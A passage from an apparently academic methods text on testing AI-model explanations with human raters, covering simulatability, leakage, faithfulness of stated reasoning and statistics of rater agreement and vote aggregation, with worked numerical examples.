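A better control is to measure how well people predict the model's answers without the explanation. Hase and Bansal had participants predict the same cases before and after seeing explanations. They used equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so that participants could not succeed by working out the true answer. In the test with changed inputs, the model's answer stayed the same only half the time, so participants could not succeed by repeating the original answer either. Only two results showed clear gains. One method improved predictions on tables of personal data by 11 percentage points, and another improved predictions on changed inputs by about 10.

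*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two rounds for written explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also account for how much room there was to improve:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The result is 1 if explanations eliminate every wrong prediction, 0 if they make no difference, and negative if they mislead.

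When people make the predictions, explanations can improve accuracy very little. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 61.4% in the first round, without explanations, and 63.4% in the second, with them, a normalized gain of about 0.05. Hong and Roth call this a modest improvement, but with about 700 predictions in each round it could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led participants to abandon a correct prediction. Without the first round, researchers would have seen only that participants were fairly accurate and very confident, and might have credited the explanations.

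Another objection is that an explanation may give away the answer. This is most serious when raters predict the model's answer to the original question. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. The model chose "exhaustion" and explained, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." Anyone could match that explanation to "exhaustion" without learning how the model chose it.

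Their control starts by checking whether someone who sees only the explanation can name the model's answer. If so, the explanation leaks. The researchers then compute the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, and take the plain average of the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}})$$

If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 percentage points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points, the ordinary average is a gain of 8 points but the adjusted score is 0. Leaking does not make an explanation bad, and Hase and colleagues estimated that 85% to 97% of human explanations in their two collections leaked. The adjustment keeps leaking explanations from dominating the result, but it also gives a lot of weight to the few that don't leak.

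Leakage affects ordinary ratings too. When crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. Ratings were not clearly related to the gain in predictive accuracy. Changing the input avoids the most direct kind of leakage, because the new question may have a different answer.

An explanation may also be helpful without drawing much on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. They studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed inputs, and used five language models as predictors. The models' own explanations produced normalized gains of 11% to 37%. When the explanations were swapped, the gain fell most for the GPT-5 family, from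 35.9% to 31.7%, and least for Gemma 3, from 35.0% to 33.2%. The models' own explanations therefore carried some extra information, but those from unrelated models provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. These figures may not apply to people, since a model's predictions in Hong and Roth's study matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Raters who saw only the original dilemma could have found the explanation clear, relevant and consistent with the choice.

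Even perfect predictions don't reveal the mechanism. If researchers had tested only the loan applications with an income of £18,000 at the same postcode and £40,000 at a new one, both models would have had a precision of 1. They could tell the models apart only by changing income and postcode separately. Choosing inputs this way requires some idea of what else the model might depend on, and it could always depend on something nobody thought to vary. Two models could also give the same answers to every possible input and work differently inside. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many tests rely on the assumption that this cannot happen, and they leave open whether the assumption is sound. Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing the model's decision process.

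A wrong prediction is not conclusive either, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that even a predictor who knew the model Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have achieved a normalized gain of only 77.8%.

One control changes the model instead of the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites earlier work on explanation methods whose output stays the same when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. Such explanations can't be about what the model learned, however convincing they look. An explanation that passes this check depends on the model but may still describe it inaccurately. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a given task or range of similar inputs. Precision fits that approach well if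 researchers report which inputs they tested.

### Judging a model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this text can show a valid route to an answer without being the computation that produced it. The text may also leave out factors that affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. As with the missing postcode, raters can't detect such omissions from the text alone.

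Researchers cannot simply check raters' judgments against an automatic faithfulness score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that such scores measure different substitutes for faithfulness, and that the conclusions drawn from them can vary between tasks and models.

An experiment can at least determine whether one written step influenced another. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether readers could identify this influence. In one problem, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the model's reasoning includes the step "Each sprint is 60 meters". Participants saw four earlier steps and had to choose the one whose removal would change what the model wrote at that point. Each participant answered 50 such questions. The researchers avoided misleading options and paid bonuses for high scores, but according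 to *State over Tokens*, readers failed to identify the causal links. A rater may be right that a conclusion follows logically from an earlier step, even if removing that step would not have changed what the model wrote.

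## Measuring agreement between raters

Without reference answers to show which raters make mistakes, researchers can usually compare raters only with each other. Agreement therefore matters more than in studies that have them, because it is often the only evidence that a score depends on the explanation and not on who read it.

But agreement only measures how consistent raters are, and consistent raters can all be wrong. Three raters who all read the arrow in the Luxury Resort rule backwards would agree perfectly that "High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" is correct. Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding the raters who disagree most, but this doesn't make the remaining verdicts more accurate.

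Disagreement between raters is more informative about their errors than agreement is. If two raters give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of explanations, their average error rate must be at least 10%, whereas if they never disagree, they could have any error rate. This reasoning works for correctness but not always for clarity, since a sentence can be clear to one reader and unclear to another.

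### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items. Its weakness is that raters agree fairly often even when they guess. Two people who toss coins to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" will agree about half the time.

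Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k,$$

where a_k and b_k are the shares of items to which each rater gives label k. Suppose Ann and Ben judge 100 explanations. Both say "correct" for 60 and "incorrect" for 20, Ann alone says "correct" for 15, and Ben alone does so for 5. They agree on 80%. Ann says "correct" 75% of the time and Ben 65%, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.575. Kappa is 0.225/0.425, or 0.53.

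Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item, who needn't be the same people each time. It uses the same fraction, but p_o is the average agreement between pairs and chance agreement comes from all the labels pooled together:

$$p_e = \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where p_k is the share of all labels that are k.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

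D_o is the average disagreement between raters of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels drawn from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when their agreement is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance. It allows for missing ratings, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts.

That choice depends on the scale. Nominal labels, such as "missed element" and "invented element", have no order, so any two different labels disagree completely. Ordinal labels, such as scores from 1 to 5, have an order, so 5 against 4 is a smaller disagreement than 5 against 1. For ordinal data, the disagreement between a lower score c and a higher score k is

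$$\delta^2(c,k) = \Big(\frac{n_c}{2} + \sum_{c<g<k} n_g + \frac{n_k}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where n_g is the number of times raters used score g. Two scores are far apart if many of the ratings lie between them.

The table shows two pairs of raters who each score four explanations. Both pairs agree on half of them and use the same scores equally often.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 1 |
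| Explanation 2 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 1 |
| Explanation 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 |
| Explanation 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.83 | −0.58 |

Nominal alpha is the wrong choice for clarity or correctness scores because it treats two raters who differ slightly on half the explanations the same as two who hold opposite views on half of them.

Correlation can be high even when raters give different scores, so it can't replace a measure of agreement. If one rater scores three explanations 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, their rankings match perfectly and the correlation is 1, but ordinal alpha is only 0.57. When Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li compared a model judge's correctness scores with their raters' average scores, the rank correlation was 0.69 and alpha was 0.59.

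### Three raters choosing between two explanations

In the first phase of Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li's study, three raters chose between two explanations of each rule and were unanimous on 48 of the 100 rules. The researchers did not report an agreement coefficient, but it can be roughly estimated.

If the three raters had chosen between the two explanations at random, they would have been unanimous on 25% of rules, because all three would have chosen the first explanation one time in eight and the second one time in eight. The observed rate is clearly higher, though still under half.

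A unanimous choice contains three agreeing pairs out of three. A two-to-one split contains one, the two raters in the majority. Average agreement between pairs is therefore

$$p_o = 0.48 + \frac{0.52}{3} \approx 0.65.$$

With two options, chance agreement is lowest, at 0.5, when raters choose each equally often. With an observed agreement of 0.653, Fleiss' kappa can therefore be at most (0.653 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.31.

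The majority's 51–49 preference for the explanations written without examples also sets a lower limit on kappa. The votes would be most lopsided if all 48 unanimous choices were among the 51. Those explanations would then have received 199 of the 300 votes, giving a chance agreement of 0.55 and a kappa of 0.22. So kappa was between 0.22 and 0.31.

Unanimity on 48% of rules is low, but the raters may not be to blame. The same model wrote both explanations, and the preferred ones scored almost the same for correctness whichever prompt had produced them. If many pairs were about equally good, even excellent raters would have had little to go on. The agreement figure alone doesn't show whether the pairs were close or the raters made mistakes. The raters would have been unanimous on 48% of rules if the better explanation was obvious for 31% of them and the choice was a toss-up for the rest, or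 if one explanation was always better and each rater independently recognized it 78% of the time.

It also gives little information about how well the raters agreed on correctness, clarity or the error counts. A coefficient for those ratings would be most informative if researchers computed it before the raters discussed their scores, because discussion can bring ratings closer whether someone spotted a mistake or simply gave in.

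### When one label is rare

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had two medical experts judge each of 114 passages from chatbot answers. Both experts said "error" for 90 passages, both said "no error" for 2, and they differed on the other 22. They agreed on 81% of the passages, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05.

To see why, count the labels. There are 228 of them, two per passage. "Error" accounts for 2 × 90 + 22 = 202 and "no error" for 2 × 2 + 22 = 26. The observed disagreement is 22/114, or 0.193. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 228 are different:

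$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 202 \times 26}{228 \times 227} \approx 0.203.$$

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.193/0.203, or about 0.05. Because 89% of the labels were "error", experts assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time, only one percentage point less than the real experts did.

The same percentage agreement can produce very different values of alpha, depending on how the agreements divide between the two labels.

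| | Both "error" | Both "no error" | Split | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medical experts | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Hypothetical: agreements divided evenly | 46 | 46 | 22 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Hypothetical: no agreement on "no error" | 92 | 0 | 22 | 81% | −0.10 |

The first and last rows differ by only two passages. Alpha is unstable when so few items carry the rare label, and Cecil and Freedman report a 95% confidence interval for it from −0.12 to 0.27.

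Some statisticians regard this sensitivity to rare labels as a defect. Suppose two raters are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of explanations, however many contain an error. But their kappa will be 0.64 if half the explanations contain an error, and 0.25 if 95% do. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, so a low kappa may be due more to the rarity of one label than to poor rating.

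Two well-known alternatives avoid most of this drop by estimating chance agreement differently. When there are two labels, prevalence-adjusted kappa always sets chance agreement at 50%, which makes the coefficient 2p_o − 1. The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of labels that are "error". This estimate falls as the labels become more lopsided, on the theory that raters who nearly always choose the same label are rarely guessing.

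Both make the medical experts look much better. However, they also give high scores to raters who label at random in the same proportions.

| Measure | The medical experts | Random labels, 89% "error" |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 81% | 80% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Medical experts probably don't label at random, and one could defend AC1 on that basis. But this is an assumption about the experts that the labels do little to support. When one expert said "no error", the other agreed only 15% of the time, compared with the 11% that random labels would give. A coefficient of 0.76 would badly mislead anyone who wanted to rely on a single expert's "no error".

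Alpha is the better warning here, but it doesn't show that the experts were careless. Cecil and Freedman mostly chose passages on which earlier labels conflicted, so they left out many that experts would have agreed on. They also point out that they can't separate slips, such as clicking the wrong button, from real differences of opinion. Publishing the three counts is most useful, because readers can then compute whichever coefficient they prefer and see how often raters agreed on each label.

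For explanations of rules, the rare label is usually "error". Suppose two raters each find a missed relation in 4 of 100 explanations, but never in the same ones. They agree on 92% of the explanations, yet Cohen's kappa is −0.04. A study in which most explanations are good therefore needs a large sample or deliberately added bad explanations for its agreement figures to mean much.

### Raters with verified answers

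Agreement can be far higher when raters have an answer to check against. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers to factual questions. Two people labelled the answers of 17 language models by checking them against verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa, computed separately for each model, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

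A verified answer can help raters notice a false premise in a question. For example, when asked in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, a model replied, "In the year 1945." The year was right, but according to the verified answer Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the reply was labelled "hallucinated". A rater without the verified answer might have confirmed the year and missed that the university was wrong.

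The verified answers may not explain the whole difference between 0.05 and 0.94, because the tasks differed in other ways. Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, built their collection of questions to have clear answers. They removed questions that were ambiguous, asked for opinions or had conflicting answers in reliable sources, and dropped law as a subject because the right answer often depended on the country. The medical passages, by contrast, were included mostly because people or a model had already disagreed about them.

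The Arabic answers were also short. Alansari and Luqman told the models to be brief, and average length ranged from about 5 to 25 words, which makes mistakes hard to miss. They also gave raters rules for many borderline cases, and two raters who follow the same rule will agree even if both think it is wrong. For example, "I don't know" counted as no hallucination, while a statement hedged with "many people believe" counted as one.

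Finally, neither label was rare, as the rate of factual hallucination ranged from 25% for GPT-5 to 85% for Noon, an Arabic model. This explains only a small part of the difference. With two labels, a kappa of 0.94 or more means that the raters disagreed on at most about 3% of answers, compared with 19% for the medical experts. If the labels had been as lopsided as the experts' were, 3% disagreement would still have given a kappa of about 0.85. Most of the difference must come from the verified answers, the choice of material, the length of the texts and the instructions, and these studies can't show how much each contributed. A fair test would have similar raters judge the same explanations under the same instructions, some with reference answers and some without.

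Raters can disagree even when they have a reference answer. For a companion set of 4,000 questions and answers, Alansari and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 on the finer type. A kappa near 1 also doesn't show that the reference is right, because if a verified answer were wrong, both raters would probably follow it and agree.

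### Counts and marked passages

All these coefficients assume that raters label the same items. When raters count errors or mark them in the text, they also decide what the items are. If one rater counts "in the Maldives" as one invention and another counts it as two, they have noticed the same problem and disagree only about what counts as one item.

Equal counts can be just as misleading. In the explanation that added "or a spa hotel" to the Luxury Resort rule, one rater might mark "spa hotel" as invented, and another might mark "high-end" because the rule specifies a price range. Their counts agree at one error each, but they have found different errors.

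Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, studied this problem for texts in which raters mark passages and assign each a category, such as "contradictory" or "misleading". They note that Cohen's kappa doesn't apply, because the number and position of the marks vary from rater to rater. They use four measures instead:

- **Correlation between counts** shows whether two raters find many errors in the same texts. Kasner and colleagues treat it as a basic check. A rater who always marks twice as many errors as another would have a correlation of 1 with them.
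- **Overlap F₁** gives partial credit when marks overlap. If one rater marks "or a spa hotel" (14 characters) and another marks "spa hotel" (9 characters), precision is 9/14, recall is 1 and F₁ is 0.78. The stricter version gives credit only if the categories match too.
- **Gamma** extends Krippendorff's alpha. It finds the best way to pair up two raters' marks, then measures how far the paired marks differ in position and category, with a correction for chance. A score of 1 means that the marks match perfectly.
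- **The empty-set score** covers texts in which at least one rater marks nothing. It equals 1/(1 + m), where m is the number of marks the other rater makes, so it is 1 if neither marks anything and 0.25 if the other marks three passages.

The last measure matters for explanations of rules, because many of these explanations have no errors to mark. Gamma is undefined when either rater marks nothing in a text, so researchers who report only gamma leave out the cases where one rater saw an error and the other saw none.

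Even careful raters get modest scores on these measures. Seven of the researchers marked errors in the same 12 short texts, which models had written from data on weather, phones and football. Although these researchers had developed the guidelines, their average F₁ was 0.44 and their average gamma was 0.40. They then selected crowd workers whose F₁ against the researchers' marks was above 0.5, and only 50 of 230 candidates qualified. The researchers later checked 108 marks from the crowdsourced part of the study and judged 49 fully correct. In another 17, the rater had found a real problem but chosen the wrong category.

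Marks in the explanation also can't show what it leaves out, and Kasner and colleagues say that the method is poorly suited to omissions. When an explanation describes a rule, raters could mark the missed elements in the rule itself. This would give one yes-or-no judgement for each element, so an ordinary kappa or alpha would apply. Invented content is harder to handle because nobody can list it in advance, but researchers can divide the explanation into fixed pieces and have raters judge each one.

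Raters can disagree even when they judge the same fixed pieces of text. Cecil and Freedman divided chatbot answers at line breaks, and their first group of raters agreed fairly well on whether a piece contained a claim (alpha = 0.79) but much less on whether a piece with claims contained an error (alpha = 0.15). The raters didn't have to agree on what counted as one claim, so two people could judge the same piece by looking at different statements.

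Researchers can also convert a complicated judgement into labels on single words. *Business as Rulesual* (2025) did this for rules that raters had extracted from business documents, because its authors knew of no established measure of agreement for structured rules. Three experts labelled words as belonging to conditions, values or actions, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.90. This is strong evidence that they recognized the same parts, but weaker evidence that they understood the rules the same way, since two people can label every word identically and still disagree about which condition leads to which action.

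## Combining ratings: majority votes, averages and adjudication

When several raters judge the same explanation, researchers have to combine their ratings, and the result can depend on the method they choose. If one of three raters marks "spa hotel" as invented and the other two mark nothing, a majority vote gives zero errors, averaging gives a third of an error, and counting everything that any rater marked gives one error.

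### The argument for majority voting

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about majority decisions in 1785. It concerns a choice between two answers, such as guilty and innocent. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If each of three raters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

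$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

where the first term covers the case in which all three are right and the second the case in which exactly two are. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. With enough raters the figure approaches 100%. But if each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority worse.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Raters who learned the task from the same misleading instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem, in which large groups can still be wrong but do better than small ones. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that independence and competence are hard to justify together. Suppose raters make the same mistakes because some rules are hard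 to read. Their mistakes on a single hard rule may well be independent, but each rater may also be more likely to get that rule wrong than right.

Voting can't make up for missing knowledge. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) studied whether models' answers met every condition in a request, such as naming explorers who weren't born in England or Portugal. They used a majority vote among five students because no single student was likely to know every topic. But if one student knows the answer and the other four guess between two verdicts, the majority will be right only 69% of the time. The students also used online research tools, which are a better remedy because they make each rater more competent.

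### Voting on errors and pooling them

Raters may be competent overall but still miss most errors. Suppose three raters work independently, and each notices a real error 40% of the time and flags an error in 5% of the explanations that have none.

| Who has to report an error | Real errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 40% | 5% |
| At least two of three raters | 35% | 0.7% |
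| At least one of three raters | 78% | 14% |

The majority finds fewer errors than one rater working alone. Adding two more raters would lower the share of errors the majority finds to 32% and raise the share found by at least one rater to 92%.

A rater's overall accuracy can hide this problem. If one explanation in ten contains an error, each of these raters judges 89.5% of all explanations correctly, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's assumption easily. The majority judges 92.9% correctly, but only because it raises fewer false alarms.

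Pooling the findings catches more errors than a majority vote, but it also flags more good explanations. In 1,000 explanations, 100 of them with an error, a majority vote would flag 35 of the bad explanations and about 7 good ones. Pooling would flag 78 bad explanations and 128 good ones, so most of the flags would be wrong. Someone therefore needs to check the flagged explanations, but there are only about 200 of them. Checking a flag is also easier than searching for errors from scratch, because once a rater has pointed out that the price range is missing, anyone can look for it.

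A majority vote works well when most raters are likely to judge each item correctly, for example when they have to say whether a one-line explanation reverses a rule. For errors that are easy to overlook, such as an invented detail in a long text, it is better to collect every error that any rater reports and then check each one. If nobody is available to check, the choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a real error or to report a false one. Missing an invented detail in medical advice could hurt someone, which is a reason to count every reported error, but a researcher who wants to claim that a model made a specific error should have reports from more than one rater.

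For pooling to help, raters must also notice different errors. If 40% of errors are obvious to everyone and nobody notices the rest, one rater, a majority and the whole group will all find the same 40%.

### Which scores counted in Rule2Text

In phase 1 of their study, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li averaged only the scores that the majority gave to the explanation it preferred. Outvoted raters hadn't scored that explanation, because each rater scored only the one they had picked.

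This procedure raises the average because it counts only the better of two explanations, while someone who uses the model will usually ask for just one. Part of the increase would appear even if the two explanations were equally good. Suppose a rater's score for each explanation is independently equally likely to be 4 or 5. The average score is 4.5. But if the rater reports only the higher score, they report a 4 only when both scores are 4, which happens a quarter of the time, so the reported average is 4.75.

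The procedure also leaves out scores from the raters most likely to criticize the winner. Raters were split on 52 of the 100 rules, so 52 of the 300 sets of scores went unused. If the outvoted raters had scored the winner an average of one point lower than the majority did, the average for correctness would have dropped by about 0.17, from the published 4.36 to about 4.2. Split and unanimous rules had nearly the same published averages, 4.37 and 4.34, but this doesn't show that leaving out the scores had little effect, because the average for split rules already excludes them.

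In phase 2, where every score counted, the average correctness score with the basic prompt was 0.42 lower than in phase 1. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the voting procedure, because the rules also differed and almost half of the winning explanations in phase 1 came from a prompt with examples. A better test would apply the phase 1 procedure to the phase 2 scores, treating the explanation each rater scored higher as that rater's choice, and compare the result with the full average.

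The procedure also makes it hard to compare prompts. Each phase 1 average (4.40 without examples and 4.32 with them) covers only the rules on which that prompt won, so the two averages are for different sets of rules.

Raters who have to choose between two explanations may pick one even when they see no real difference. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by offering "tie" as a third option. Their model detects unsupported claims and explains its verdicts, and three raters compared 120 of its explanations with GPT-4o's. On readability, a majority chose "tie" in 63% of cases. When all three raters gave different answers, they discussed the case and voted again.

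### Means, medians and counts

When raters use a graded scale, researchers can report the mean, the median (the middle score) or the most frequent score. The table shows how these differ for three sets of ratings.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Most frequent | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 3.33 | 4 | None | 1 |

The mean uses every score, but one harsh rater can lower it considerably. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which raters may not have intended.

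With three raters, the median works like a majority vote. It is at least 4 exactly when at least two raters gave a 4 or higher. A single outlying score therefore has little effect on the median, even when that score is the right one. If two raters give an explanation a 5 and the third gives it a 2 after noticing that it reverses the rule, the median is still 5. The lowest score works more like pooling, and a low one is a good reason to look at an explanation again. There is no most frequent score when all three raters give different scores. Shang and colleagues used the most frequent score only when all three scores were within a point of each other, which guarantees that it exists and equals the median.

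Averaging raters' error counts does not correct for errors they miss. If every rater notices 40% of errors and raises no false alarms, an explanation with five errors will get an average count of about two. Adding raters makes that average more stable but no closer to five. A median doesn't help either. If three raters each find a different error, the median count is one, even though they found three errors in total. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li averaged their raters' counts, so the 0.53 errors per explanation in phase 1 would be too low if raters missed more errors than they wrongly reported. To combine the errors that different raters find, researchers need to record which elements each rater marked as well as how many.

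Voting on each element separately can even produce a result that every rater disagrees with. Suppose one rater thinks that an explanation of the Luxury Resort rule misses the accommodation type, another that it misses the price range, and another that it misses the variable. Only one rater considers each element missing, so by majority nothing is missing and coverage is 1, even though all three raters consider the explanation incomplete. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Researchers should decide before the rating begins whether to vote on elements or on the overall verdict, because otherwise they could pick whichever result they preferred.

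### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters an equal say. If researchers had reference answers, they could mark each rater's work and weight the votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates without such answers. They were thinking of medical records, where a patient's true answer may be unavailable. For yes-or-no judgements about errors, the method works as follows:

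1. Estimate the probability that each explanation contains an error, starting with the share of raters who reported one.
2. Treat these probabilities as provisional answers and use them to calculate how often each rater finds real errors and raises false alarms.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each explanation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let π be the share of explanations with an error, and let s_j and f_j be the rates at which rater j finds real errors and raises false alarms. Let x_j be 1 if rater j reports an error and 0 if not. The probability in step 3 is

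$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{\pi A}{\pi A + (1-\pi)B},$$

$$A = \prod_j s_j^{x_j}(1-s_j)^{1-x_j}, \qquad B = \prod_j f_j^{x_j}(1-f_j)^{1-x_j}.$$

A is the chance of getting these ratings if there is an error, and B is the chance of getting them if there isn't.

Suppose again that one explanation in ten contains an error, and that each of the three raters finds 40% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct explanations. If only one rater reports an error, the probability that the explanation contains one is 26%. If two do, it is 82%. Now suppose one of the three is a better rater, who finds 80% of errors and wrongly flags only 1% of correct explanations. If only this rater reports an error, the probability is 78%, but a majority vote would reject the report.

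The method has to judge raters largely by how well they agree with one another, so if two novices share a misunderstanding and an expert doesn't, the expert will look like the unreliable one. The estimates also need a lot of data. In a study of 100 rules with ten real errors, each rater's detection rate would depend on about ten cases, and nobody would know for certain which ten.

Crowdsourcing made this kind of estimate more useful because some workers choose bad labels to maximize their pay, as Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. MACE estimates which raters to trust and which labels are right, again without known answers. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or picks one without regard to the item. This assumption fits people who click at random better than careful raters with different standards. A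 strict rater who counts an implied price range as a missed relation is applying a rule, but would look unreliable beside two lenient raters.

### Removing raters until they agree

Researchers can also use reliability estimates to remove raters altogether. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked five crowd workers per tweet whether the person who wrote it would stay in the city it came from for less than a day, up to 30 days, or longer. For each batch, they used MACE to calculate every worker's competence, discarded all the ratings from the lowest-scoring worker, and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha. They repeated this until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of only 2.5 ratings, partly because the researchers also discarded work that failed basic checks.

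Because the researchers stopped removing workers once alpha was high enough, the 0.68 doesn't measure how well people agree on this question. Even random guesses can pass such a filter. If five people guess yes or no on ten items, the chance that some pair agrees on at least eight is over 40%. Agreeing on eight gives a pair a kappa of about 0.6 if both people use the two labels equally often.

Agreement among the remaining workers is also weak evidence that they were right. Yu and colleagues had language models answer the same question and combined their labels in the same way. The people's combined label matched the models' on only 36% of tweets, below the 46% expected by chance given how often each group used each label. The models may have made most of the mistakes, but the researchers found typical errors on both sides. For a tweet about buying supplies at a church, the models answered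 more than 30 days and the people answered less than a day. The people had apparently judged the visit to the church instead of the stay in the town.

Removing raters for reasons unrelated to their agreement with others is safer. Yu and colleagues required workers to spend at least five seconds on each task, and Xing and colleagues excluded workers who failed questions with known answers. Researchers who filter by agreement should report alpha before and after filtering and how many ratings they removed.

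### Discussion and adjudication

Researchers can ask raters to discuss their differences instead of combining their ratings with a formula. Discussion helps most with errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm, since one rater can show the others what they missed. It works less well when raters defer to the most confident or senior person. In the program-repair study by Nguyen Tung and colleagues, for example, the third annotator who joined the discussion had more experience than the other two. This annotator could have corrected their mistakes, or they could have simply deferred. Researchers can look for signs of deference by recording every rater's judgement before the discussion and checking whose changed afterwards.

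In adjudication, someone reviews the disputed cases and makes the final decision. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts, for instance, mostly reviewed passages on which earlier labels conflicted. Reviewing only disagreements saves time, but it leaves out errors that every rater missed. If three raters each find 40% of errors independently, all three will miss about 22% of them. Checking a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would show how common such errors are.

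Adjudicators also need to know what the raters found. An adjudicator who sees only the explanation and its source has to search for the error again. If adjudicators, like the raters, find only 40% of errors, they will wrongly clear most of the bad explanations that the raters flagged. Showing them the marked passage and the rater's reason avoids this, although it may make them too ready to accept a false alarm.

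### Disagreement as information

All these methods treat disagreement as something to settle. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argue that this is often a mistake, because a sentence can have several reasonable interpretations, which can be found by asking many raters. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, a 2026 study of expert judgement, credits Davani and colleagues (2022) with showing that majority votes can erase important differences between raters. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published at seven venues between 2020 and 2025, also object to treating human disagreement as technical noise.

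Three raters may not reveal a disagreement among readers. If 30% of readers understand a sentence differently from the rest, there is a 34% chance that a group of three raters will include none of them. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) lists small numbers of raters, along with majority votes, as reasons why datasets fail to capture disagreement.

This argument applies to some judgements more than others. Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which is much too strong for the correctness of an explanation of a rule. The explanation "High-end accommodation is a luxury resort" reverses the Luxury Resort rule no matter how many people accept it. But an explanation can be clear to an engineer and unclear to a hotel guest without either of them being mistaken. Jury theorems don't apply here because, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point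 out, they assume that one option is objectively correct.

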